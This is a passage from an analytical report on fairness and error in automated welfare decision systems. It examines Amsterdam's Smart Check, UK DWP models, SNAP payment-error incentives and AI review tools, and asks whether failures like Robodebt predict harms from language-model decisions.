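Training the model only on investigated claims removes that distortion, because the error rate is 5% in both samples. But it can create the opposite distortion if officials investigated people in South only after a strong tip-off. They might then have found 100 errors in 500 cases, a rate of 20%, and South would look four times as risky as North. Leaving the district out of the model may not help if rent or type of work reveals where someone lives.

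The most dependable remedy is to investigate some claims at random, whatever their score, and use the results to train and test the scoring model. Those results are still only as reliable as officials' decisions about what counts as an error.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took unusual care in trying to build Smart Check, a fair risk score for welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city gave journalists its code and documents and ran tests for them on its own data.

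Caseworkers had been screening applications for mistakes and passing the doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. The city intended Smart Check to take over this screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and select them with less bias than its caseworkers did.

It chose a type of model designed to show how each feature affects the score. The model used 15 features, none of which was gender, ethnic background or another legally protected characteristic. It sent anyone with a score above 0.56 to an investigator.

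The city trained the model on past investigations, and admitted that staff had been subjective in labelling cases as "investigation worthy". More than half of the training cases had that label, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. This gap makes the 0.56 cut-off look far too low. Among training cases split evenly between the two labels, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 that a case deserves investigation. If only 7% of real applicants deserve it, the odds fall to 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of around 9%. (This assumes that the scores were accurate for the training data and that the caseworkers' 7% was about right.)

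### Four measures of fairness

The city tested whether its first model treated different groups equally well, and the result depended on which measure it used.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
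| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of people with nothing to investigate does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The false discovery rate is 100% minus precision, and the false positive rate is the false-flag rate from earlier sections. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but flags against them were more likely to be right.

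Such conflicts are hard to avoid if one group has more cases that deserve investigation. With p for the share of such cases in a group, and d for the share of them that the model flags, rearranging the precision formula gives

false-flag rate = d × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

Suppose that in each of two groups, a model finds half of the cases that deserve investigation, and half of its flags are right. If 10% of cases deserve investigation in the first group and 20% in the second, the model wrongly flags 5.6% of the remaining cases in the first group and 12.5% in the second. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person whose case does not deserve investigation is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second.

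A more accurate model could reduce the gaps in both precision and false-flag rates, so Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another is slightly too strong. Still, an imperfect model can't make all four measures equal while p differs between groups. The value of p may also be unreliable. The figures in the table imply that officials had labelled about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones as worth investigating, and some of that difference could reflect the officials' bias.

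The city decided to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It regarded the false discovery rate more as a measure of the model's efficiency than of harm to vulnerable people.

### What happened in live use

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, but apparently non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

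To correct this, the city reweighted the training cases. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. The gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap in false-flag rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct.

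From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and they found problems hardly any more often than before. In November the city announced it was dropping the project.

A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had balanced the groups using one set of past cases, and new applicants would not necessarily show the same pattern. The city also couldn't compare the model with its caseworkers over the same months, because the model had completely replaced their screening. It could have done so if it had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers.

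Amsterdam at least measured the outcomes of its live trial and acted on them within months. The model was unfair despite its careful design, and without those measurements the city might have believed it had succeeded.

### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

New Universal Credit claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP uses a machine-learning model to flag requests with a high risk of fraud, and an official decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses how fairly this worked in 2024-25, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

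DWP doesn't tell the official the score, or even that the model referred the case. It also mixes in randomly chosen requests, including some that the model rated as low-risk. Hiding the score should reduce automation bias, and it loses very little because the score contains nothing an official could verify. The officials who checked Dutch childcare files also had no explanation of the score, but they knew it was high.

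The random sample also lets DWP measure how much the model improves on random selection. The department says the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraudulent requests. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample had been high-risk, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, so DWP presumably either sampled the same proportion of each group or adjusted the result.

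Calculating precision, the share of referrals that are actually fraudulent, requires the fraud rate among all requests as well as the ratio of 2.9. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, precision would be about 6%, and most referrals would be wrong. If 20% were fraudulent, precision would be 58%. The assessment gives neither the fraud rate nor the precision. It also counts a referral as correct whenever the official refuses the advance, so a wrongful refusal would make the model look better.

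The next table compares groups of claimants. A 2 in the first column of numbers means that the model referred that group's requests twice as often as the comparison group's. In the last column, a 2 would mean that officials refused twice as large a share of the group's referred requests.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
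| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the results for older people and non-UK nationals needed attention and said it would retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment.

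The department treats a result as good if the referral rate and the share of referrals that are correct move in the same direction. The model passes this test for couples because it refers them less often and its referrals of them are less often correct. But a referral of a couple is only about a quarter as likely to be correct as one of a single person, which suggests that the model still refers too many couples.

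The result for nationality is different on Amsterdam's chosen measure. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be correct, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Non-UK nationals were therefore also at least 2.27 times as likely to have a request referred and then approved. DWP assured the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, that nationality is not one of the model's risk factors (IMA, 2026). As in Amsterdam, leaving out a characteristic did not prevent a large difference between groups.

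A wrong referral by DWP's model does much less harm than one of HMRC's suspensions did. Half of the applicants whom the model referred and an official then approved were paid within a day of asking, while most other applicants were paid the same day. DWP can justify acting on a weaker flag if a mistake usually delays payment by one day. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and some applicants may have had no money for food while they waited.

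### The trial for Universal Credit reviews

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which existing Universal Credit claims staff check in its Targeted Case Review programme. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's permanent secretary, said that human judgement would remain central and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. DWP is keeping some of the model's criteria secret so that people cannot use them to avoid detection.

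The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2024-25 figures for advances support this objection on age and nationality but not on illness, since the model referred people with a reported illness 63% less often than others. Illness is not the same as disability, which DWP couldn't measure directly because too few referred claimants had answered its equality questions.

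The Lab also said that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors. That figure probably comes from DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which gives the same percentage. Between 2022 and March 2025, staff completed 1,149,940 reviews and found something incorrect in 243,600 of the claims. The count includes underpayments, so it does not measure fraud or even overpayment. It also depends on what staff entered, and DWP acknowledges that these entries can contain mistakes.

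The figure supports the Lab's point that most people are reviewed needlessly, since about 906,000 reviews found no error. There is little evidence about the burden this places on them. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) conducted the first empirical study of the programme, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, but interviewed only 22 claimants.

The 21% is also a poor benchmark for the new model. The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024-25, when DWP did most of the reviews. The mix of cases may have changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that claims became more accurate. According to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, the programme began with lower-risk claims from the pandemic. If DWP compares the model's results in 2026 with an average from earlier years, it could mistake a change in the claims for an effect of the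 model. It should use the model and its existing method on similar claims at the same time, and review both sets without telling staff which is which.

### Why American states are buying AI checks

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gave American households $95.7 billion to buy food in the 2025 financial year. The federal government pays for the benefits, but from October 2027 states with high error rates must pay a share. This could affect dozens of states (WTOP News, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, 2026).

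| State's payment error rate | Share of benefit costs it must pay |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Above 10% | 15% |

For the first year, states can use their error rate from either 2025 or 2026. Only nine states were below 6% in 2025, and the national rate was 10.6%. States with very high rates can delay paying for up to two years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticises this as unfair to states with lower rates. A Senate committee has approved a farm bill that would postpone the whole arrangement, according to a Congressional Research Service note of October 2026.

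The steps in the scale give states a strong incentive to get just below a threshold. Suppose a state pays out $1 billion a year in benefits and has an error rate of 6.1%. Reducing the rate to 5.9% would correct only $2 million of errors but avoid a $50 million bill.

The error rate combines overpayments and underpayments, most of which are unintentional, as CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* explains. It excludes wrongful refusals of eligible applicants, because the government measures those separately. A state could therefore lower its error rate by demanding so many documents that people with complicated but valid claims gave up. An AI check that helped the state do this would look successful, because it would lower the rate that determines how much the state pays.

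### What the states have published

*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, by Newsweek reporter Suzanne Blake, summarises what four states are doing, drawing largely on a Proof News investigation.

| State | Tool | Results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which uses AI and written rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case | 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential errors |
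| Nevada | SAS software that gives potential errors a risk score, for about $1 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments identified in the first two months, according to SAS |
| West Virginia | The same SAS software, for nearly $900,000 | None yet; the state expects full operation by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning, for which lawmakers approved $4 million | None yet |

Michigan's result comes to less than $9 per review, and it counts potential errors, some of which may be false flags. Officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. Nevada says its system has not led to wrongful refusals or delays, but the state would need to independently check a sample of refused applications to know that. Neither result shows how many errors staff would have found without the software.

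Michigan's plans have attracted particular attention because of MiDAS. Unlike MiDAS, MiCARA checks cases before the state pays, and an eligibility specialist makes the decision. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has still written to the state to warn that eligible applicants could miss out on benefits. It wants evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The request is reasonable, because an average accuracy figure could hide poor results on both kinds of application.

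### A simulation of cheaper reviews

The most detailed comparison of the two tools is Alex Chohlas-Wood's simulation, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. It models reviews by experienced staff before a state pays, to find the cheapest way for a state to get its error rate below 6%.

Every month, state auditors re-examine a random sample of SNAP cases in detail, which gives the simulation a record of real errors. Chohlas-Wood trained a risk model on cases from 2022 and 2023 and used it to rank cases from 2024. He compared reviewing the highest-risk cases, reviewing AI flags, and a combination in which staff check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases.

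The risk model was real, but no language model read any files. Chohlas-Wood created the AI flags by taking the errors that auditors had recorded, deleting some at random and adding false ones. He assumed that AI could detect errors such as a mistyped wage, but not income that the household never reported. These were his main assumptions:

- AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and 80% of its flags are right.
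- A reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged.
- Without a flag, a reviewer takes 10 minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

In his data, 27 jurisdictions (states or the District of Columbia) started at or above 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where risk scores alone and the combined method both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

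Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. If staff spend 5 minutes on each flag, 80% of flags are right, and staff correct 80% of the real errors, they spend about 7.8 minutes per corrected error. If they search parts without a flag and one in five contains an error, they spend 100 minutes per corrected part.

Chohlas-Wood varied his assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Cost of risk scores alone, relative to the combined method |
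|---|---|
| None | About 7 times |
| Checking a flag takes 2.5 minutes, or 10 | 8.0 times, or 4.2 |
| Searching part of a case takes 5 minutes, or 20 | 3.5 times, or 14.0 |
| An ordinary search succeeds 80% of the time, or 90% | 2.8 times, or 2.5 |
| The risk scores are much more accurate | 4.0 to 4.7 times |
| The ranking puts every case with an error first | 3.0 times |

The results of using AI flags alone depended most on which errors the software could detect. This method brought only 14 jurisdictions below the threshold if the software missed errors such as a failure to verify information, but all 27 if it could also detect unreported income. The combined method was less sensitive to which errors the software could detect, and brought at least 24 jurisdictions below the threshold in all these tests.

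The simulation's assumed search time looks too long. Its main assumption is that checking both earned and unearned income takes 20 minutes per case, and its fastest test assumes 10, but it cites a state where experienced caseworkers did both in less than 5. Cutting the time for each check from 10 minutes to 5 halved the cost ratio, from about 7 to 3.5. Halving the time again, to match the real caseworkers, would reduce the ratio to around 1.8 if the same pattern held. But such a quick search might correct fewer than half of the errors.

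Chohlas-Wood never varied the share of correct flags separately, although nobody has established that 80% of a language model's flags would be correct on real SNAP files. If only 40% were correct, staff would have to check twice as many flags to correct the same errors. This would take about as much staff time as spending 10 minutes on each flag, which reduced the ratio to 4.2. Together with the faster searches, the lower share could remove almost all of the combined method's advantage.

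The simulation also assumes that a false flag only wastes a reviewer's time. But a reviewer might believe the flag and change a correct payment, as caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment did when they followed wrong suggestions. For example, if staff checked 10,000 flags, 2,000 of them false, and accepted 10% of the false ones, they would introduce errors into 200 correct cases.

In most of the scenarios, the reviews cost much less than even the smallest share of benefits the state would otherwise have to pay, which is still a reason to check more cases before payment, with or without AI. But the costs leave out software development and the time caseworkers spend correcting errors. States' error rates in the data are also generally a few percentage points below the official ones, so reaching 6% would probably be harder than the simulation suggests.

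### What a field trial would have to measure

A state could first run the software on cases its auditors have already examined. Chohlas-Wood suggests comparing the flags with independent human assessments, using the original documents and the state's written policies. This would show how many errors the software finds and how many of its flags are wrong. If about 80% of flags are right, a random sample of 246 flags would be enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. Michigan's 17,500 reviews may already have produced that many flags.

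The state would then need a trial on live cases to find out how staff use the flags. It could randomly assign cases to reviewers with flags, reviewers with only a risk score, and reviewers with neither. Auditors who didn't know which method staff had used would re-examine a sample from each group. They would need to count the errors reviewers corrected, the errors reviewers missed, and the correct cases reviewers made wrong.

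The trial should also include refused applications, because the payment error rate excludes them. Chohlas-Wood recommends measuring how long applicants wait, how many extra documents they have to provide, and whether eligible people get the right amount. A tool that reduced payment errors by a quarter but made families wait another three weeks for food might not be worth having.

### Checking notices against the law

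AI could also check what an agency tells a claimant. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that tests whether the explanation in a benefit notice is consistent with the law. They tried it on CalFresh, California's version of SNAP.

In one system, a language model helped turn California's CalFresh regulations into formal rules with a fixed vocabulary. The system puts the facts of a case and the agency's explanation into the same form. A program called a solver then determines whether the rules, facts and explanation can all be true together. If they can't, it identifies a small set of conflicting statements and the legal provisions they came from.

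Suppose an agency tells a household that it was refused because its income of $2,000 was above the limit, but the limit for a household of that size is $2,200. The solver would find a contradiction and identify the rule on income limits. An adviser could use this result in an appeal, and an agency could run the check before sending the notice.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the system on 50 appeal decisions about income, residency, citizenship, resources or student status. They report that the system found breaches of legal requirements in explanations that would look reasonable or complete to a human reader. They did not have the original case files, so they reconstructed the notices and facts from the published decisions. People who appeal also aren't typical of everyone who receives a notice, so the 50 cases can't show how often CalFresh notices are defective.

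The method depends on translating the regulations correctly. If the language model leaves out an exception, the solver will apply the wrong rule every time. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla prioritized linking each rule to its legal source over covering the law completely, which at least makes it easier for a lawyer to check the translation.

A contradiction means that the explanation does not justify the decision, although the decision may still be right for another reason. Finding no contradiction does not show that the facts in the explanation are true. A notice telling Dana that she earned £640 between 8 and 21 March, and was therefore entitled to only £30, would pass because the sum follows from the rules, even though she did the work in February. The solver could have been more useful against Robodebt if DHS had been required to state in each notice how it calculated the person's income. An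 explanation that relied only on a yearly total divided by 26 would have contradicted a rule requiring evidence of income in each fortnight.

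## Whether these failures predict harms from AI decision systems

People who cite Robodebt as a warning about AI may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that such harm is possible, that it happens often, or that whatever caused it will cause it again.

One well-documented case is enough to show that harm is possible. The agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS took money from people because of outputs that nobody had verified, and an agency could act on a language model's output in the same way. But knowing that harm is possible is little help in deciding whether to use a particular system, because manual decisions can do harm too.

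We can't estimate how often automated systems do harm from the famous failures alone, because we would also need to count the systems that worked. Forty known failures would be alarming among 50 systems but much less so among 5,000.

The claim about causes is the most useful, because an agency could use it to judge a system before switching it on. Five causes recur in the failures described so far: data unsuited to the legal question, faulty records, a burden of proof shifted to the claimant, weak review by officials, and pressure to save money. Whether these failures predict harms from AI decision systems depends largely on how many of these causes using a language model would remove.

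### The argument that the causes will return

In *Robodebt*, an essay on what the scheme can teach governments that want to use AI, Moynihan calls such cases "canaries in the coalmine" for policymakers who expect software to make up for staff cuts. He uses "automation" for any system in which data determine the default decision, whether or not it involves AI. Robodebt's defaults were that income was steady and that failure to respond confirmed a debt. Senior officials measured success by gross savings and dismissed warnings their own compliance officers gave in early 2016. They could have made the same choices with more advanced software.

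Moynihan adds that proposals to make people report their work to keep Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, also assume stable incomes. If he is right, they repeat one of Robodebt's mistakes. He objects to automatic decisions that impose losses, not to automation as such, and he praises automatic Medicaid renewals. This distinction is sensible, since a mistaken renewal costs the government money, while a mistaken debt takes money from someone who may have very little.

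The Royal Commission partly blamed automation itself. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The MiDAS figures are consistent with this, because the error rate was about half as high when staff had some part in the decision.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, could make it harder to establish who was responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that unless governments register these agents, evidence of which one acted, and on whose authority, may not be available afterwards. It compares this with Robodebt, which research attributes to the lack of an auditable layer between the policy and its operation, with no register of data sources, no channel for escalating problems and no published criteria for review.

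The comparison is only partly convincing. A proper register would have made it easier to identify the debts calculated by averaging. But better records would not have stopped the department from averaging, which it continued to do despite the tribunal's rulings.

In a lecture on Robodebt and other Australian failures, Carney argues that legal reform has improved remedies for individual grievances but has not adequately dealt with mass grievances or the structural forces that cause them. The unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which continued while the Royal Commission was sitting, support his view.

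### The argument that AI is a different case

Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26. A lawyer quoted by IDM points out that it was "not technically an AI system", and MiDAS also followed fixed rules. Their failures cannot show how often a language model would misread a payslip.

Some commentators blame people. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at the university, says that people misjudged what the machine could do and that the machine itself did not fail. Her colleague Dana McKay calls the scheme a misuse of AI decision-making and warns about biased data. Her description fits the Dutch risk model better than Robodebt. GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* quotes a commentator, Hagen, who thinks the "Robo" in the name has unfairly discredited all government AI, including tools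 that could help people get assistance.

Graycar and Masters (2021) go further in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, arguing that the process was malign and meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. The Royal Commission criticised officials for giving so little thought to the effect on recipients, which suggests indifference more than intent.

Blaming people for these failures weakens the claim that AI is dangerous in itself, but not the prediction that agencies will use it harmfully. Ministers and managers would still decide what data the model uses, what happens when a claimant doesn't reply, and how to measure success. The prediction is weaker where those decisions have changed. For example, Australian departments must now state whether a new proposal needs legislation, which should make another Robodebt harder to start, with or without AI.

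A separate objection is that agencies should compare software with the imperfect human processes it would replace, not with perfection, as Coglianese and Lai (2022) say in *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese lists limited memory, fatigue and ageing among the physical limits on human decision-making. For example, a tired official may overlook a payslip on page 40 of a file, whereas software would read it.

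This is a fair standard, but a list of human weaknesses does not show that AI would do better, any more than Robodebt shows that it would do worse. The trial in Colorado compared unemployment staff with and without AI, and those without it did just as well. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, also accept that the promise of automation depends on responsible decisions about when and how to use it, and Robodebt's managers did not make such decisions.

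Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers, even suggestions that were right 53% to 73% of the time raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points, from 49%. Suggestions that were right 80% to 93% of the time raised it by 24 points. But these caseworkers have to know about many programmes, so an agency's own specialists would probably gain less. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in which caseworkers' use of a chatbot tended to decline.

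Language models are also improving quickly. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests them on questions people ask about American food benefits, and policy experts validated the marking criteria. In a study published in June, the best of 12 models scored 68.1%. By 12 October, a newer model had reached 76.9%.

The models could search the web and ask the person follow-up questions. When they could do neither, their average score in the June study was 28.2%. Answering the public's questions differs from making a determination, but a model that loses almost a quarter of the marks is not ready to decide cases alone.

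Language models could also help write the fixed rules that other software follows. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports experiments in using them to turn benefit policy into computer code. The models did better when the policy was simple and the instructions were detailed, and the report concludes that people must review the results.

### What a language model would do to each cause

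The table compares the five causes with what is known about language models. The judgements in the middle column assume that the agency changes its software but not its rules or targets.

| Cause of past failures | Effect of a language model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data that do not answer the legal question | Keeps it | No software can recover fortnightly earnings from a yearly total; the model would need payslips or similar documents |
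| Faulty records | Removes some errors and may add others | A model can notice that a payslip and an entry disagree, but not that a return journey is missing from every file; *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumed its accuracy and did not measure it |
| Burden of proof shifted to the claimant | Keeps it | The agency decides what silence means, as it did under Robodebt and MiDAS |
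| Weak review | May worsen it | In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 18 points from 38%, on the 35 questions where they could be compared |
| Pressure for savings | Keeps it and may worsen it | Automation let Robodebt send as many notices in a week as officers had reviewed files in a year; there is no direct test with language models |

The evidence is strongest on unsuitable data, because the problem follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how people behave. It is weakest on savings. Cheaper checks could help claimants if the agency put the savings into verification, but they could also lead it to pursue weak flags it previously had no time for.

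Caseworkers in the experiment agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often, so they were poor at catching the software's mistakes. Most chatbots still improved the caseworkers' average score. An agency could therefore make fewer errors overall while its staff caught a smaller share of those that remained. Claimants would be better off on average, but those whose cases the software got wrong would have less protection.

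A language model might also help claimants by explaining a letter or asking a useful question. In Vals AI's tests, letting models ask follow-up questions raised their scores by about 24.5 points on average, much more than web search did. A follow-up question would help Dana Hale, whose shop had paid her late, but only if the agency waited for her answer before cutting her allowance.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

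Robodebt applied the same calculation to everyone, so an auditor who found in a sample that it misjudged people with irregular earnings could infer that it would misjudge others like them. One court declaration could cover a whole class of debts, and the government could withdraw them without investigating what each person had earned.

A language model may misread one payslip and read the next one correctly. A random audit would still estimate how often this happened, even if the errors followed no pattern, but it wouldn't identify the wrong files outside the sample. If a tribunal corrected one claimant's file, the agency would also learn little about anyone else's, so it might have to recheck them all.

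Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used real data on homeless households in St. Louis to test how consistent language models were. They asked a model which of two households should get more intensive help, for about 40% of all possible pairs, and combined the answers into a ranking. They then repeated the process and compared the two rankings. For 698 families, the correlation between the rankings was 0.13 with one model and 0.28 with another, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

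These were small models that the researchers could run on their own computers to protect the data. The two runs may also have used different random pairs, which could explain some of the disagreement. In a separate test, several larger models gave fairly consistent answers about each pair over ten attempts. Better models may therefore be much more stable, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

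Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same file might treat two similar claimants differently because of how they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tests for this on several subjects, including questions about 50 American government benefits, and finds overall that models change the facts they give based on how the user talks. A fixed formula that used only dates and amounts could not be affected by how a claimant writes.

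Language models' errors are partly systematic, however. Vals AI found that strong and weak models had trouble with similar kinds of question, especially those involving local office procedures, recent policy changes or several rules that interact. An agency could recheck files that raise such questions first. But if models share weaknesses, a second model may repeat the first one's mistake, so agreement between them is not independent evidence.

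Small error rates also add up when a decision depends on many facts. Suppose a language model has to establish ten facts in each file, such as the date of a payslip and the number of people in the household. It gets each one right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The share of files with no errors is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599

Only about 60% of files are error-free, so about 40,000 in every 100,000 contain at least one mistake, although a supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. For 95% of files to be error-free, the model would have to get each fact right about 99.5% of the time.

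The share of error-free files depends on whether errors occur independently. Up to 95% of files could be error-free if the errors all came from the same badly scanned files, but only 50% would be if no file contained more than one error. Some errors, such as a misspelled middle name, would not affect the payment.

Review could help a great deal. If an official caught half of the wrong facts and never changed a correct one, accuracy on each fact would rise to 97.5%, and about 78% of files would be free of error. If the official caught 90%, about 95% of files would be free of error. The same arithmetic applies to people, so a caseworker who was right about each fact 95% of the time would also make an error in 40% of files. The agency needs to know the error rates of both the system and its caseworkers before it can choose between them.

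### How the known cases were chosen

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) has the largest collection of relevant cases. It examines 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithms, 30 of them classed as government benefits. Challengers won or obtained a change in 21 of those 30 and lost in two, while seven were still open. They therefore succeeded in 91% of the finished cases, but this is not the rate at which the systems fail.

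Stewart found the cases through legal databases, enforcement actions, academic surveys, investigative journalism and campaign groups' records. Each case had to involve an adverse decision that someone had formally contested. This rule excluded systems that paid people correctly, as well as systems that wrongly cut off people who never complained.

Known disputes can give a distorted picture of how often systems fail. Suppose governments run 1,000 systems and 100 of them fail badly. If half of the failures and 1% of the sound systems lead to a known dispute, a list of disputed systems contains 50 failures and 9 sound systems, so 85% of the listed systems are failures. If 500 of the 1,000 fail and the dispute rates stay the same, the list contains 250 failures and 5 sound systems, so 98% are failures. The two lists have similar shares of failures, although failure is five times as common in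 the second case.

Two of Stewart's cases, *Ledgerwood v. Arkansas* and *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho), concern Medicaid care for disabled people. Claimants challenged formulas that helped determine how much care the state would provide. Stewart records that the claimants in both cases obtained full access to the evidence and succeeded. Arkansas changed its system, and Idaho disclosed its method.

The cases show that people can successfully challenge a formula once they can see how it works. They don't show how many other people the formulas treated correctly, or whether the assessments the formulas replaced were any fairer. Both cases also predate the use of language models in benefit decisions, so they are better evidence about institutions than about how AI makes mistakes.

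Despite its label, the collection also includes cases that aren't about benefits. Among them are British school exam grades, visa applications, an audit of New York City's law on hiring tools, and two entries from the dispute over the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. Because of these cases, and because MiDAS appears twice, counting entries exaggerates the number of separate benefit systems that have failed.

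Stewart does not claim that access to evidence causes people to win, since lawyers may take only strong cases and weak ones may end before they are recorded. One researcher coded all the cases, and the coding is not entirely consistent. The text describes three unsuccessful cases, involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having access to evidence, but the appendix lists all three as having none. Using the appendix would change the success rate without access from 1 in 11 to 1 in 14, but the main pattern would remain.

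Selection also makes it hard to identify causes. Robodebt was under pressure to save money, and MiDAS may have been too, but almost every government programme is under some pressure of this kind. If the successful systems were under just as much, this pressure would not help an agency predict which systems will fail.

Some causes can be established without comparing these failures with systems that worked. Arithmetic shows that averaging income can produce a debt the person doesn't owe, and HMRC's late check of employment records shows how many suspensions an earlier check would have prevented. It is therefore reasonable to expect the same harm wherever an agency repeats the same step, though nobody knows how many agencies will.

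### Evidence that would test the prediction

A public register could remove much of the selection problem if agencies had to record every system before it started, along with its purpose, the decisions it affects and any savings target. They would later add its error rates and whether they had kept, changed or abandoned it. Amsterdam's Smart Check would appear as a system that the city tested and dropped, alongside systems that worked well and never made the news. If systems with savings targets and weak verification were no more error-prone than the rest, that would weaken the claim that these features cause failures.

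Those error rates should come from random audits of all decisions, including refusals and cases where nobody complained. The agency would have to publish how many decisions it made, how many it sampled, how many of those were wrong and how many it could not settle. DWP's error estimates and the American audits of food benefits already provide some of these figures, but they cannot isolate the effect of AI unless agencies also record which decisions involved it.

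Claimants could test a system too. Stewart proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own case to see whether the result changes. If the system is meant to detect fraud, they would do this through a licensed representative. Someone in Dana's position could describe the late payment in different words. If the system's answer changed, she would have good grounds for an appeal, although an unchanged answer could still be wrong.

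A randomised trial like the one outlined for food benefits could compare AI with manual decisions if it had enough cases. If officials alone made errors in 10% of cases and AI reduced this to 5%, a trial with about 430 cases in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, it would need about 4,700 in each group. A small trial could therefore show that AI improved ordinary accuracy and still miss a rare error that cost some families their whole income.

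A trial is also a poor way to test how pressure for savings affects staff. They may be more careful when they know that researchers will check their work than they would be in the third year of a programme that is behind on its savings target. The audits could show the effect of that pressure only if they continued for as long as the agency used the system.
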